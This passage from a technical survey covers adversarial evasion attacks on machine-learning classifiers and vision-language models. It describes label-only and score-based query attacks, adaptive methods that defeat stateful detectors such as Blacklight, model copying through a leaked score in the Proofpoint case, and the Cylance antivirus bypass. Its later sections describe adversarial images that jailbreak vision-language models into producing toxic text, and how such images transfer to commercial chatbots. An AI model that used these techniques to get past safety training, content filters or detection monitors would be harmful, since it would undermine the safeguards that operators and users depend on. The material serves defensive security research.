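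Brendel and colleagues' attack changed pictures about as little as white-box attacks do, but it used about 1.2 million predictions per picture on an ImageNet network. DeepFool, a white-box method, needed 7 predictions and 37 gradients. However, Brendel and colleagues' attack used the 1.2 million predictions to run until it converged, and it needs far fewer to find a change that people can barely see. In one targeted example, the altered picture clearly looked like a cat after about 10,000 queries, while the classifier still called it a Dalmatian.

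Brendel and colleagues also attacked two Clarifai services, one for recognising more than 500 brands and the other for more than 10,000 celebrities. Clarifai returned scores, but they ignored these and used only the top name. The services were harder to fool than the research networks, and some of the altered pictures had slightly noticeable noise. The Boundary Attack also worked against defensive distillation, which had hidden the gradient from earlier attacks, because it can find the boundary from labels alone. It needed only slightly larger changes on MNIST digits than against undefended networks, and about twice the squared distance on CIFAR-10.

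The Boundary Attack gets nothing from its discarded moves except a guide to step size. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the failures as well as the successes to estimate a gradient direction:

ĝ = (1/B) Σ_b φ(x + δu_b)·u_b

Here x is a point on the boundary, each u_b is one of B random directions, δ is a small step, and φ is +1 if the probe gets the label the attacker wants and −1 otherwise. The average points towards the side where the attack succeeds. This works only at the boundary, because elsewhere every φ has the same value and the random directions roughly cancel. The attacker therefore uses halving to return to the boundary after every step.

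Better methods have greatly reduced the number of queries needed to attack a classifier using only its labels. In tests on a ResNet-50 ImageNet classifier, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, needed a median of 4,555 queries with the Boundary Attack and 1,752 with HopSkipJumpAttack to reach the same ℓ2 distance. RayS, a later method that changes every pixel by the same amount and searches only for which pixels to raise and which to lower, reached an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 in 328 queries. Any wrong label counted as a success in these tests, which is easier than the targeted attacks of Ilyas and colleagues, so the figures are not directly comparable with 2.7 million. But the 234-fold increase in queries was measured with 2018 methods, so it is not a reliable guide to how much protection a service gains by hiding its scores today.

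### Prices, rate limits and rounded scores

In 2018, Clarifai's filter for sexual images cost $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the median attack would have cost about $22 with full scores, $113 with the top score and $6,500 with labels alone. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright mention that Google Cloud Vision allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, an attacker with one account could have made the 11,550 queries needed with full scores in under seven minutes, and the 2.7 million needed with labels alone in 25 hours. A limit high enough for business customers barely slows an attacker who can see scores, and an attacker with several accounts can shorten the wait by splitting the queries between them.

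Rounding is a compromise between showing scores and hiding them. If the detector in the example rounded to one decimal place, all three scores would appear as 0.9 and the attacker would see no slope. But the attacker can use larger probes. Raising the first feature by 0.05 would lower the score to about 0.80, which appears as 0.8. Each point where the rounded score changes is also a boundary, so the attacker can find the 0.85 point by repeatedly halving the interval around it, then work down to lower scores without first finding a benign input.

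A service can also add random noise to its scores, which Brendel and colleagues considered an easy way to disrupt gradient estimates. However, an attacker can average the noise away with more queries, as Athalye's group did with randomised defences. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) proposes a way to protect scores against score-based attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Detecting runs of similar queries

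All these attacks send many nearly identical inputs, which ordinary customers seldom do. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed looking for this pattern instead of judging each picture separately. Their detector stores each account's recent queries and measures the average distance from each new query to its nearest neighbours among them. If that distance is too small, the service bans the account.

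Chen, Carlini and Wagner trained a neural network to reduce each picture to a short list of numbers that stays similar when the picture is rotated or shifted. Comparing pixels directly would not work well, because even a slight rotation changes most of them. They set the alarm threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary training pictures, and acknowledged that a real service might need a lower rate. At 0.1%, a service with a million ordinary queries a day would get about 1,000 false alarms.

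An earlier evaluation measured the defence by how many accounts an attacker would use up. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) made the same measurement on CIFAR-10. The detector compared each query with 50 neighbours, so an account lasted for about 50 queries. An attacker who opened a new account after each ban needed 21 accounts for HopSkipJumpAttack, 18 for NES and only two for Square, a fast score-based method. Success rates were between 98% and 100%. How well the defence works therefore depends on how expensive it is to open an account.

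*Blacklight* (2020) removes this dependence by fingerprinting every query and comparing the fingerprint with those of earlier queries from all accounts. The system reduces the precision of the pixel values, computes hashes (short codes) for many overlapping segments of the picture and keeps 50 of them. If a new picture shares too many hashes with an earlier one, the service refuses to answer. *Blacklight* reports that the system often detected attacks after a handful of queries. In a harder test, the attacker knew the exact gradient and so needed far fewer queries. The system caught all the attacks that used a slow white-box method and 81% of those that used PGD.

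Feng and colleagues confirmed that six standard attacks failed against Blacklight on three sets of images. They then built attacks that adapted to the defence. A refusal shows that two queries were too similar, so the attacker can use halving again to find the smallest spacing between probes that the defence usually accepts. The attack continues at that spacing and replaces any probe the service refuses. Wider spacing makes the gradient estimates rougher, but they are still good enough for the attack.

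The adapted NES attack succeeded against Blacklight on 99% of CIFAR-10 pictures and on all those from ImageNet and CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity faces. Each test used 100 pictures and allowed up to 100,000 queries per picture. On CIFAR-10, the attack took about 1,540 queries on average, compared with about 900 against an undefended model. Attacks using labels alone also worked, although the targeted ones lost more of their effectiveness. The adapted HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on only half of the ImageNet pictures, and its successes took 27,620 queries on average. Feng and colleagues estimated that, at 2023 service prices, the extra cost to the attacker ranged from less than $1 to about $18 per picture.

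They also tried to repair the defence:

- A stricter similarity threshold raised Blacklight's false alarms from 0.2% to 0.9% of about a million ordinary images, and every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time.
- When they replaced its fingerprints with two established methods of matching pictures, the adapted NES attack succeeded 99% and 96% of the time.
- Combining Blacklight with a second detector still left Square with a success rate of 95%.

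They considered returning random labels instead of refusals, so that the attacker would not know which queries the defence had caught. But an attacker could look for randomness in the answers, and anyone who sent the same unaltered picture twice might get a wrong label.

False alarms are hard to avoid because some harmless customers send similar pictures. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of successive stills from a security camera, which both Blacklight and the detector by Chen, Carlini and Wagner might flag. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate of such defences and relates them to the false-alarm rate. Newer detectors may use other evidence, such as runs of queries whose two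 highest scores are almost equal, since these lie close to the decision boundary.

Attacks have also continued to improve. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports that a label-only attack with randomised queries evaded Blacklight, which detected 95% to 100% of the competing attacks. Blacklight therefore still works against attackers who ignore it, but those who plan for it have had several ways round it since 2023.

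### When some queries cost more than others

A content filter reacts to what a user uploads even if it does not compare queries. A social network may publish a harmless photograph without comment but block a forbidden one and record a violation. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore argued that counting all queries equally misrepresents the attacker's cost, and proposed

cost = Q_total·c_0 + Q_flagged·c_flagged

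Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number the classifier labels as bad, c_0 is the ordinary cost of a query, and c_flagged is the much larger extra cost of a flagged one. In tests on ResNet-50, between 50% and 84% of the queries in existing label-only attacks received the label the attacker was trying to escape, so a real filter would flag them.

Binary search is partly responsible for the number of flagged queries, because about half of its queries land on the malicious side of the boundary. Finding the boundary to within 1/1024 of the distance between the benign and malicious inputs takes ten queries, about five of which are flagged. An attacker can instead start at the benign input and move towards the malicious one in steps of 1/1024, stopping at the first flagged query. This takes up to 1,024 queries, but only one is flagged. A compromise is to take up to 32 large steps,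 stop when one is flagged, and then search that step in 32 smaller ones, which takes at most 64 queries and gets two flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues compare this to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking, using as few eggs as possible.

The researchers applied the idea to RayS and attacked a commercial filter for sexual images. The attack worked even though the filter returned only a whole-number score from 1 to 5. They counted scores of 4 and 5 as flagged, and tested 200 ImageNet pictures that another filter had marked as sexual. The original RayS needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, to reach a median change of 32 brightness steps. The modified version needed 311 queries to reach the same change, but only 79 were flagged. The changes were noticeable but did not hide what the pictures showed.

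Meta's published policy at the time restricted an account for a day after seven violations. On that basis, Debenedetti and colleagues estimated that the original attack would use up about 25 accounts and the modified one about 12. They were less optimistic about attacks that minimise the ℓ2 distance, because the modified versions sent hundreds of times as many queries in total. That would be worthwhile only if one flagged query was as bad for the attacker as about 1,000 ordinary ones. They guessed from the limits at Facebook and Twitter that the true ratio was between 1,000 and 10,000.

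This way of counting changes how dangerous each level of access appears. An attack that uses scores usually needs the fewest queries, but it starts from the malicious input, and almost every probe is labelled malicious until the attack succeeds. All three probes in the two-feature example would count as violations. Attacks that approach from the benign side send more queries but attract less attention. Score-based attacks are therefore better suited to a service like Google Cloud Vision, where customers can send all kinds of pictures, than to a filter that punishes users for what they upload. Debenedetti and colleagues doubted that any security-critical filter would return scores at all, and some systems, such as network intrusion detectors, may not even show the attacker a label.

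Transfer attacks avoid both kinds of monitoring because the target receives only the finished example. Chen, Carlini and Wagner accepted that their detector could not catch these attacks and recommended combining it with a classifier trained to resist transferred examples. However, if the attacker builds the surrogate from the target's answers to queries, the target receives those queries first and will flag some of them.

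## An email filter copied from the scores it leaked

Proofpoint Email Protection, a commercial filter, wrote its model's scores into each email's headers, lines of technical information that mail programs normally hide. In 2019, two security researchers, Pearce and Landers, collected these scores, trained their own model to reproduce them and used it to learn which words made the filter score an email as more or less safe. They then wrote malicious emails that the real filter scored as safer. *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019) provides the code that accompanied their talk at DerbyCon, a security conference. The attack became known as Proof Pudding.

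NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) lists the leak as a vulnerability in versions of the product up to 8 September 2019. The entry classifies it as an "incorrect comparison", a category of software error too general to explain much about a leaked score. *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, lists a low severity of 3.7 out of 10. The leak gave an attacker information rather than control of a machine, and the rating does not measure how many malicious emails that information could help deliver.

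### How the researchers built the copy

MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2020), a regularly updated catalogue known as ATLAS, describes the attack. The researchers sent many emails through the filter and read the scores from the headers. Each email had several scores, so they used correlations to pick the one that best reflected the filter's overall judgement. This score generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher values for safer messages. They trained a neural network to predict it from a "bag of words", which records the words in an email but ignores their order. They searched this copy of the filter for the words that raised or lowered the score most, and used these findings to write the emails that got past the real filter.

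The copy was a surrogate model, and sending the finished emails to Proofpoint was a transfer attack. The surrogate only had to match the filter most of the time on which words helped or hurt an email's chances of getting through, so building it did not require the filter's parameters or design. A bag-of-words surrogate misses other signals the filter may use, such as the sender's reputation.

MITRE does not say how many emails the researchers sent or what share of the malicious ones got through, so the case shows that the method can work against a commercial filter, but not how reliably. The attack was a demonstration by researchers at the company Silent Break Security. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, which republishes the MITRE entry, classes it as an exercise.

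Copying the filter has two advantages over the query attacks on image services. Those attacks need thousands of queries for each picture, whereas an attacker who trains a surrogate collects the training data once and can then test any number of emails on it without querying the filter again. The training emails can also differ widely from one another, so a defence that looks for runs of nearly identical queries has little to detect.

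### What a score gives away

In the earlier example of a detector with two features, three scores revealed both slopes. If such a detector is linear, the slopes are its weights, so the same three scores are enough to copy it completely.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) turned this into a general method in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. In logistic regression, a simple and widely used classifier, the confidence score p satisfies

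log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

The attacker chose x and can compute the left side from the returned score, so each query gives one linear equation for the unknown weights w and constant b. A model with 10,000 features has 10,001 unknowns, and 10,001 well-chosen queries are enough to find them all. Copying takes more queries if the scores are hidden, but Tramèr and colleagues found that it is still possible. A score between 1 and 999 can carry about ten bits of information, while a yes/no verdict carries at most one, so it can take ten verdicts or more to match one score.

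A neural network has no such simple equations, so the attacker trains a surrogate on its outputs instead. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017) gave the first systematic demonstration of the whole attack, from copying a model to evading it, using only the labels it returned. They had the target label a small set of inputs and trained a surrogate on the result. They then used the surrogate's gradients to create new inputs in the directions where its output changed fastest, had the target label those too, and trained the surrogate again. This concentrated the queries where they were most informative about the decision boundary. After several rounds, they used the surrogate to make adversarial examples with the fast gradient sign method. A classifier hosted by MetaMind, a commercial service, misclassified 84% of them.

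Researchers later used the same approach against a Kaspersky antivirus product, according to MITRE. The product computes a file's features on the user's computer and sends them to a classifier in the cloud. The researchers never saw the cloud model or its scores, but they learned which features it used by taking apart the software on the computer. They scanned a collection of malware and clean files, labelled each file with the product's verdict and trained surrogate models on these labels. They then altered malware along a surrogate's gradient while keeping its harmful function, and most of the altered files evaded the product.

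### One addition that worked across many files

Cylance, an antivirus product owned by BlackBerry, used a neural network to classify program files as malicious or benign. In July 2019, the Australian company Skylight Cyber announced that it could get most malware past the network by appending text from a particular video game. A program normally ignores data added at its end, so the malware still worked. But the classifier read the added text and strongly favoured files that resembled the game. SecurityWeek, a trade news site, reports that scores often moved from −900 (clearly malicious) to 900 (harmless).

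Attacks on image classifiers usually compute a new perturbation for each picture. Skylight found one δ that worked for most inputs x, so it could be reused from file to file. The addition could also be as large as necessary, because nobody checks whether a program file still resembles the original. Biggio and colleagues had similarly evaded PDF detectors by adding keywords, but they used gradients to choose them. Skylight found the bias by studying Cylance's engine and model directly, which required far more access than reading scores from email headers.

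Reports of the success rate differ:

| Source of the figure | Files tested | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Skylight's own account | 384 malicious files | close to 90% |
| SecurityWeek | 384 malicious files | over 83% |
| CERT Coordination Center | not stated | about 85% |
| Cylance's internal tests | not stated | 50% |

Skylight also claims success with all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019, in an account excerpted in the AI Incident Database. The lower figures come from SecurityWeek and from *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice by the CERT Coordination Center, a US centre that handles reports of software flaws. The notice also gives Cylance's own figure of 50% and notes that an attacker would need little effort at either rate. Even someone without the skill to rewrite malware could append text to it.

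Skylight had given Cylance no time to prepare a patch. According to SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass*, the company replied within days that this was "not a universal bypass". It said that the technique got past only one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances. Cylance made three changes:

- It added checks to the parser, the component that extracts features from a file, so that manipulated features would not affect the score.
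- It strengthened the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight.
- It removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop Skylight's text and make similar attacks take more work, but it did not expect an easy solution. It considered heavy reliance on a few features a common weakness of machine learning, and it thought the remaining features almost certainly still left attackers enough to manipulate. It advised developers to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning, and customers to add a second layer of detection, such as one in the email server.

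### How attackers evade classifiers in practice

Researchers carried out all the attacks described so far in this section. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence of what criminals do. In 2020, the research firm Gartner had predicted that 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples by 2022. In August 2022, Apruzzese's group searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. Two reports matched the keyword "evasion", and six matched "adversarial machine learning". A keyword search misses incidents described in other words, and companies do not report every failure, so the group also examined the logs of a commercial phishing detector.

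The 100 phishing pages that Vassilev and colleagues cite come from this study. The detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages in July 2022. Among those imitating the 40 most popular targets, it sent human analysts 9,174 that it could not classify with confidence. Two of the researchers worked through these until they had found 100 that looked like deliberate evasion. Attackers had changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, and cropped the logo or other content on 20. The company name was missing from 16 pages and the logo from 13. Some pages used more than one trick, so the full list of counts adds up to 147. Many of these tricks stop software from reading the text in an image, and phishers have used them for decades.

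Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the attackers probably had not used gradients, since easier methods worked, but they could not prove it because only the people who made the pages could confirm how they did it. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) reused the 100 pages to study how users perceive them. It repeats this caution and treats the pages simply as a collection of tricks seen in the wild.

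The sample is also biased towards the conclusion, because it contains only pages that left the detector uncertain. The analysts would never have seen a page that the detector confidently accepted, and confident acceptance is the goal of a well-optimised adversarial example. An attack through a surrogate would be especially hard to find, because most of the work happens on the attacker's own computer. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks are common, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare.

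An attacker can also search systematically without using gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes, tests them and keeps the best. The results of such a search could be hard to distinguish from those of a patient person.

No clear case of a criminal using gradients has emerged since. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites Apruzzese's group as saying there is no concrete evidence of such a case in network intrusion, though it did not do a new search. MITRE added the phishing pages to ATLAS in September 2025 as a real incident. According to its entry, the altered logos fooled the model that detects imitated brands, but other parts of the system still flagged the pages.

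Two ATLAS entries from November 2025 concern identity checks at banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. In one, a team from the security company iProov got past live face recognition on mobile phones by feeding it face-swapped video. The other describes ProKYC, a tool on sale to criminals that generates forged identity documents and matching selfie videos. Like a prompt typed from scratch, these fakes have no original input that they must stay close to.

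An older ATLAS case needed even less technology. A man used stolen identities to claim unemployment benefits in California, with forged driving licences that showed him in various wigs. ID.me's system correctly matched the licences with his selfies, because both showed the same man. He made at least 180 fraudulent claims, dozens of which succeeded, and received at least $3.4 million.

### What research threat models leave out

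A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on machine-learning attacks or defences that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. They found that 89% of the papers considered only deep learning and 63% used images, while just 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection. Only 20% included experiments on real machine-learning systems. The papers also used threat-model terms inconsistently, with one defining a white-box attacker as someone who knows the training data and another as someone who does not.

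Their main criticism is that researchers usually model an attack on a single classifier, whereas a real attacker faces a whole system. Facebook's defence against spam has four layers. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts and the third for unusual behaviour. Only the fourth examines content, using the kind of classifier that research papers attack. A program that sends thousands of similar images in quick succession may therefore never reach the content classifier. A blocked attacker usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and may get different responses to the same input. This makes it much harder to collect the clean pairs of inputs and answers that a surrogate needs, which Proofpoint's headers had supplied.

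Apruzzese and colleagues also object to measuring the effort of an attack only by its queries. They analysed a 2021 contest in which teams had to alter ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would accept them, without changing how the pages looked. The detectors returned a probability for each page. Four teams succeeded completely, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners considered copying the detectors but decided that this would take too many queries, so they relied on their knowledge of web pages instead. The winning team had two people and finished on the 42nd and last day, while the third-place contestant, working alone, finished on day 12. The fourth-place team sent by far the most queries, but had probably automated them and put in little work. A criminal might well prefer the third- or fourth-place method to the winning one.

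The effort an attack takes also explains why some companies give adversarial examples a low priority. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in a 2022 online discussion that computing the perturbation is easy, but building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious common mark is hard. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if someone used them at scale. Skylight's method has the weakness he described, since every file contains text from the same game, which defenders can search for. Battista Biggio, whose group had helped found the field, replied that the attacks still reveal when a model has not learned what its designers expected. Apruzzese and colleagues thought both were right, because Berlin had mass attacks in mind, while many researchers assume a subtle attacker who picks a few targets.

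## Altered images given to vision-language models

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts pictures, so a user can show it a photograph and ask what is in it. Most large commercial chatbots have this ability, and some AI agents use it to operate a computer from screenshots. Anyone who controls part of the picture can try to influence the model's answer without changing the text prompt.

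### How a picture reaches the language model

A language model looks up each text token in a fixed table and replaces it with a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. All later calculations use these vectors. In the most common kind of vision-language model, a vision encoder divides the picture into small squares and computes a vector describing each one. A smaller network, the projector, converts these into vectors of the kind the language model expects. The language model then reads a single sequence:

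[P(E(x)), t_1, …, t_n]

Here x is the picture, E the encoder, P the projector, and t_1 to t_n the vectors of the text tokens. The language model computes next-token probabilities from this sequence as it would from text alone.

An attacker who changes text must choose from a fixed set of vectors at each position, such as 100,000 vectors for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. An image can be changed more gradually. Brightening one pixel by one step slightly shifts the vectors the model computes from the image, which slightly changes the probability of every possible answer. An attacker with full access to the model can therefore compute how each pixel affects the probability of a chosen answer and use projected gradient descent (PGD) to alter the image, as they would against an image classifier.

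### The red traffic light

NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, a blog post from January 2026, demonstrates an evasion attack on PaliGemma 2, an openly available model that combines the SigLIP vision encoder with the Gemma 2 language model. The picture shows a red traffic light, and the question is always "should I stop or go?" The attacker has full access to the model but can change only the picture. PaliGemma 2 answers "stop" when the picture is unaltered.

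NVIDIA first changed pixels across the whole picture, following the gradient to increase the raw score of "go" minus the raw score of "stop". This difference is the classifier's margin with the sign reversed. Early in the run, "stop" scored 13.1 and "go" scored 11.8, which made "stop" almost four times as probable. By the end, "stop" scored 5.6 and "go" scored 13.7, which made "go" about 3,400 times as probable. PaliGemma 2 always picked the highest-scoring token in this test, so it answered "go".

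The same procedure worked with "eject" as the target answer. Designers of a system built around this question would not expect that answer, and a conventional classifier with the labels "stop" and "go" could not give it.

NVIDIA also tried a patch, which began as a small white square in the picture whose pixels the attacker could change by any amount. This is more realistic for an attacker who can put a sticker on an object but cannot edit the camera's image. NVIDIA found that such patches would probably fail as real stickers, because they must be positioned exactly to the pixel and are also sensitive to lighting, shadows and camera noise. An attacker can make a patch more reliable by averaging over many simulated positions, rotations and brightness levels while computing it, much as Athalye's group averaged over randomised defences.

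When a model receives an altered image through a screenshot, no camera or lighting disturbs the pixels. NVIDIA gives the example of an agent that reads a web page on which the attacker has bought a banner advertisement. The attacker still has to predict where the banner will appear and how the agent will resize the screenshot.

NVIDIA recommends that developers secure the system around the model by checking both inputs and outputs, adding separate safety controls, and considering what the rest of the system would do with an unexpected answer. A program that accepts only "stop" and "go" would reject "eject", but it would still accept an incorrect "go" at a red light, which is the more dangerous error.

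The experiment uses one picture and one small model, with no conventional classifier for comparison, so it shows that the old attack still works but not that vision-language models are more vulnerable to it. In *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues fine-tuned vision-language models for driving tasks such as recognising traffic signs. They found that these models, without any adversarial training, were more robust to unfamiliar attacks than conventional networks.

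### Aiming at a string of text

NVIDIA compares PaliGemma 2 to a classifier with as many classes as there are tokens, but this comparison covers only one-token answers. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token answers and 10^50 ten-token answers. An attacker can target any of them by raising the log-probability of the whole answer, whereas an attack on a classifier uses the score of a single label. Both attacks use the gradient with respect to the pixels in the same way.

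The attacker rarely needs to specify the whole answer, because each new token depends on the ones before it. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) found that a model that began its answer with harmful text went on producing it. They therefore optimised images only to make the model produce the first words.

The attacks targeted three open vision-language models: Mini GPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter. GPT-4's image input was not yet available to the public. The altered images made every model produce the chosen toxic text in every test. LLaVA needed the smallest changes, on average about a third of the size needed for the next most vulnerable model. LLaVA and Mini GPT-4 are both built on the language model Vicuna, so details of how developers connect the image component to the language model can matter a good deal.

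Carlini and colleagues also attacked Vicuna through text, using the two strongest automated methods they knew of. Neither succeeded more than 8% of the time, even with 30 tokens under the attacker's control. This could have meant that Vicuna's training to avoid harmful output had worked. To check, the researchers tested the methods on an older model, GPT-2, using cases where a brute-force search had already found a text that produced the desired token. The better method solved only 11% of these cases, and 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Since the methods missed solutions that existed, their failure against Vicuna was poor evidence of safety.

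The difference between 100% and 8% therefore mostly reflects how much easier it is to search for adversarial images than for adversarial text. The comparison was also uneven, because the image attacker could change every pixel with practically no limit, while the text attacker had 30 tokens. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search would find harmful text prompts too.

Success is also harder to judge when a model answers in open-ended text. Carlini and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer contained the toxic word. In one of their text attacks, Vicuna swore at the user, then said it was joking and offered to help, and this counted as a success. Such cases were rare, but a word search cannot distinguish a brief lapse from a complete failure of the model's safeguards. The traffic light example did not have this problem because the answer was a single word.

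### Pictures that worked on one model only

All of these results required full access to the model. Someone attacking a commercial chatbot would have to prepare the picture on a surrogate model. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested whether that works, using more than 40 open models. They tried to make universal pictures, each of which would get a model to comply with many different harmful requests. Another language model, Claude 3 Opus, scored how harmful and useful the answers were.

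A picture optimised against one model always succeeded against that model, usually within a few hundred steps. It had almost no effect on other models, even those that shared a vision encoder or language model with the one attacked. Optimising a single picture against eight models at once took about as many steps as attacking one. The resulting pictures worked on all eight models but on none outside the group.

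Altered images transferred partially only between nearly identical models. In one test, the target was a copy of the attacked model that had received additional training data. The image raised the target's score for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. Further training of the same model gradually removed the effect. When the attacker had eight very similar models, transfer to a ninth was nearly complete, with one exception. Images never transferred to a model that had the same parts as the others but whose developers had first trained the projector alone, before training it together with the language model.

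Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that altered pictures transfer poorly between models because a picture gives the attacker too much freedom. By their rough count, a 20-token text attack has at most 10^100 possible inputs, while a picture of 512 by 512 pixels has about 10^2,000,000. Some of those pictures will break eight models at once by exploiting peculiarities of each model rather than a weakness they all share. If this is correct, the freedom that makes pictures easy to optimise also makes the resulting attacks hard to reuse. They stress that transferable pictures may still be possible. They found none despite serious efforts, but say that better optimisation might change the result.

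Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose a different explanation, based on the distinction between changes to a model's input and changes to its internal numbers. Suppose two networks give the same score to every input, but one stores that score in its first internal number and the other in its second. A change to the input that lowers the score in one network also lowers it in the other. Subtracting 1 from the first internal number lowers the score in the first network but not in the second.

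In their general version, the internal numbers φ(x) of the first network produce the output w·φ(x). The second network holds the same information transformed by a matrix Q and computes the same output. If an attacker adds δ to the internal numbers, the output shifts by

w·δ in the first network and w·(Qδ) in the second.

These are equal only if the two networks' internal arrangements line up. If Q is a random rotation of 4,096 numbers, the best attack on the first network has on average about 1.2% of its strength on the second, and is as likely to push the output the wrong way as the right way.

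Gupta and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer between ten CIFAR-10 classifiers that differed only in their random initialisation. Perturbations of the pixels transferred well, while perturbations of the internal layers mostly did not. They argue that text is the real input of a vision-language model and that an image acts more like a change to its internal activations, since it arrives through a projector that each developer trains separately. The projectors' output vectors had little in common across models. When they skipped the projector and optimised those vectors directly against the language model, the attack transferred.

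The argument fits the target with the separately trained projector, but it relies on an analogy when it treats a picture as something other than input. Pixels are a shared input, just as words are, and perturbed pixels transfer between ordinary image classifiers. The theory also treats models as rotated copies of one another, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks are not.

### Transfer to commercial models since 2025

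Attacks on closed models have improved greatly for the simpler aim of making the model describe a picture as if it showed something else. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, alter a source picture until several public vision encoders represent it much like a target picture. They then send the altered picture to a commercial model they did not query while preparing it.

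Earlier attacks of this kind had mostly failed. Li and colleagues noticed that the failed perturbations looked like uniform noise, and that the models sometimes answered with vague words such as "blurry" or "abstract". Their method compares a different random part of the picture at each step, so a perturbation has to contain recognisable details of the target. In March 2025 they reported success rates above 90% on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

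Newer models resist that version better. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, found that it succeeded on only 29% of pictures with GPT-5.5 and 22% with GPT-5.4. Their own method also matches local parts of the two pictures and varies brightness and colour during the optimisation to make the perturbation less dependent on any one encoder. It averaged 75% on six commercial models and 86% on six open ones. Two older methods stayed below 1% on the same commercial models. According to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), direct transfer to commercial models is weaker because they differ more from the surrogates, which likely explains the gap between open and commercial targets.

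In August 2026, Jia and colleagues repeated the test on five more recent models, with 1,000 pairs of pictures for each:

| Model | Better of two earlier methods | Jia and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

They had the attacked model describe both the altered picture and the target picture, and GPT-4o rated how similar the two descriptions were. A rating of at least 0.5 out of 1 counted as a success. The average rating across these five models was 0.54, so in many of the successes the description probably named the right subject but missed other details. Li and colleagues had added a second measure, based on keywords from the target picture, to rely less on a judge model's ratings.

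*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), the source of one of the two earlier methods, reports much higher rates for it on even newer models: 60% on GPT-6 Astra, 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Jia and colleagues measured between 25% and 32% for the same method on the GPT-5.6 models, but with their own choice of surrogates. The difference may come from the tests as much as from the models, so these rates are more useful for comparing methods within one study than for ranking models across studies.

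Cleaning the picture before the model reads it gives limited protection. On a smaller set of 100 pairs per model, Jia and colleagues' attack succeeded 86% of the time without a defence. The success rate was 80% with JPEG compression and 59% with the most effective of six defences, a neural network that tries to restore the original picture. The attack was not adapted to these defences, and an attacker who planned for them might succeed more often.

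Images meant to make a model break its safety rules, the kind Schaeffer's group studied, still transfer much less reliably. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) reports average success rates of 17% on GPT-4o, 30% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 35% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, all models from 2024. An earlier method reached between 6% and 12%. The attack could change each pixel by twice as much as Jia and colleagues allowed. Its success rate also depended on the set of harmful requests, ranging from 11% to 59% on Gemini.

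The later work therefore supports a narrow reading of Schaeffer and colleagues' result, that pictures which override safety training are hard to transfer, but contradicts the broader reading that vision-language models resist transferred pictures in general. Gupta and colleagues' account suggests why pictures that only change a description transfer more easily. To change a description, the attacker only has to make the target's vision encoder respond as it would to a real picture of something else, and the projector and language model can then work normally. To override a refusal, the attacker has to push the language model into unusual behaviour through a projector they have never seen.

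## Altered text given to language models

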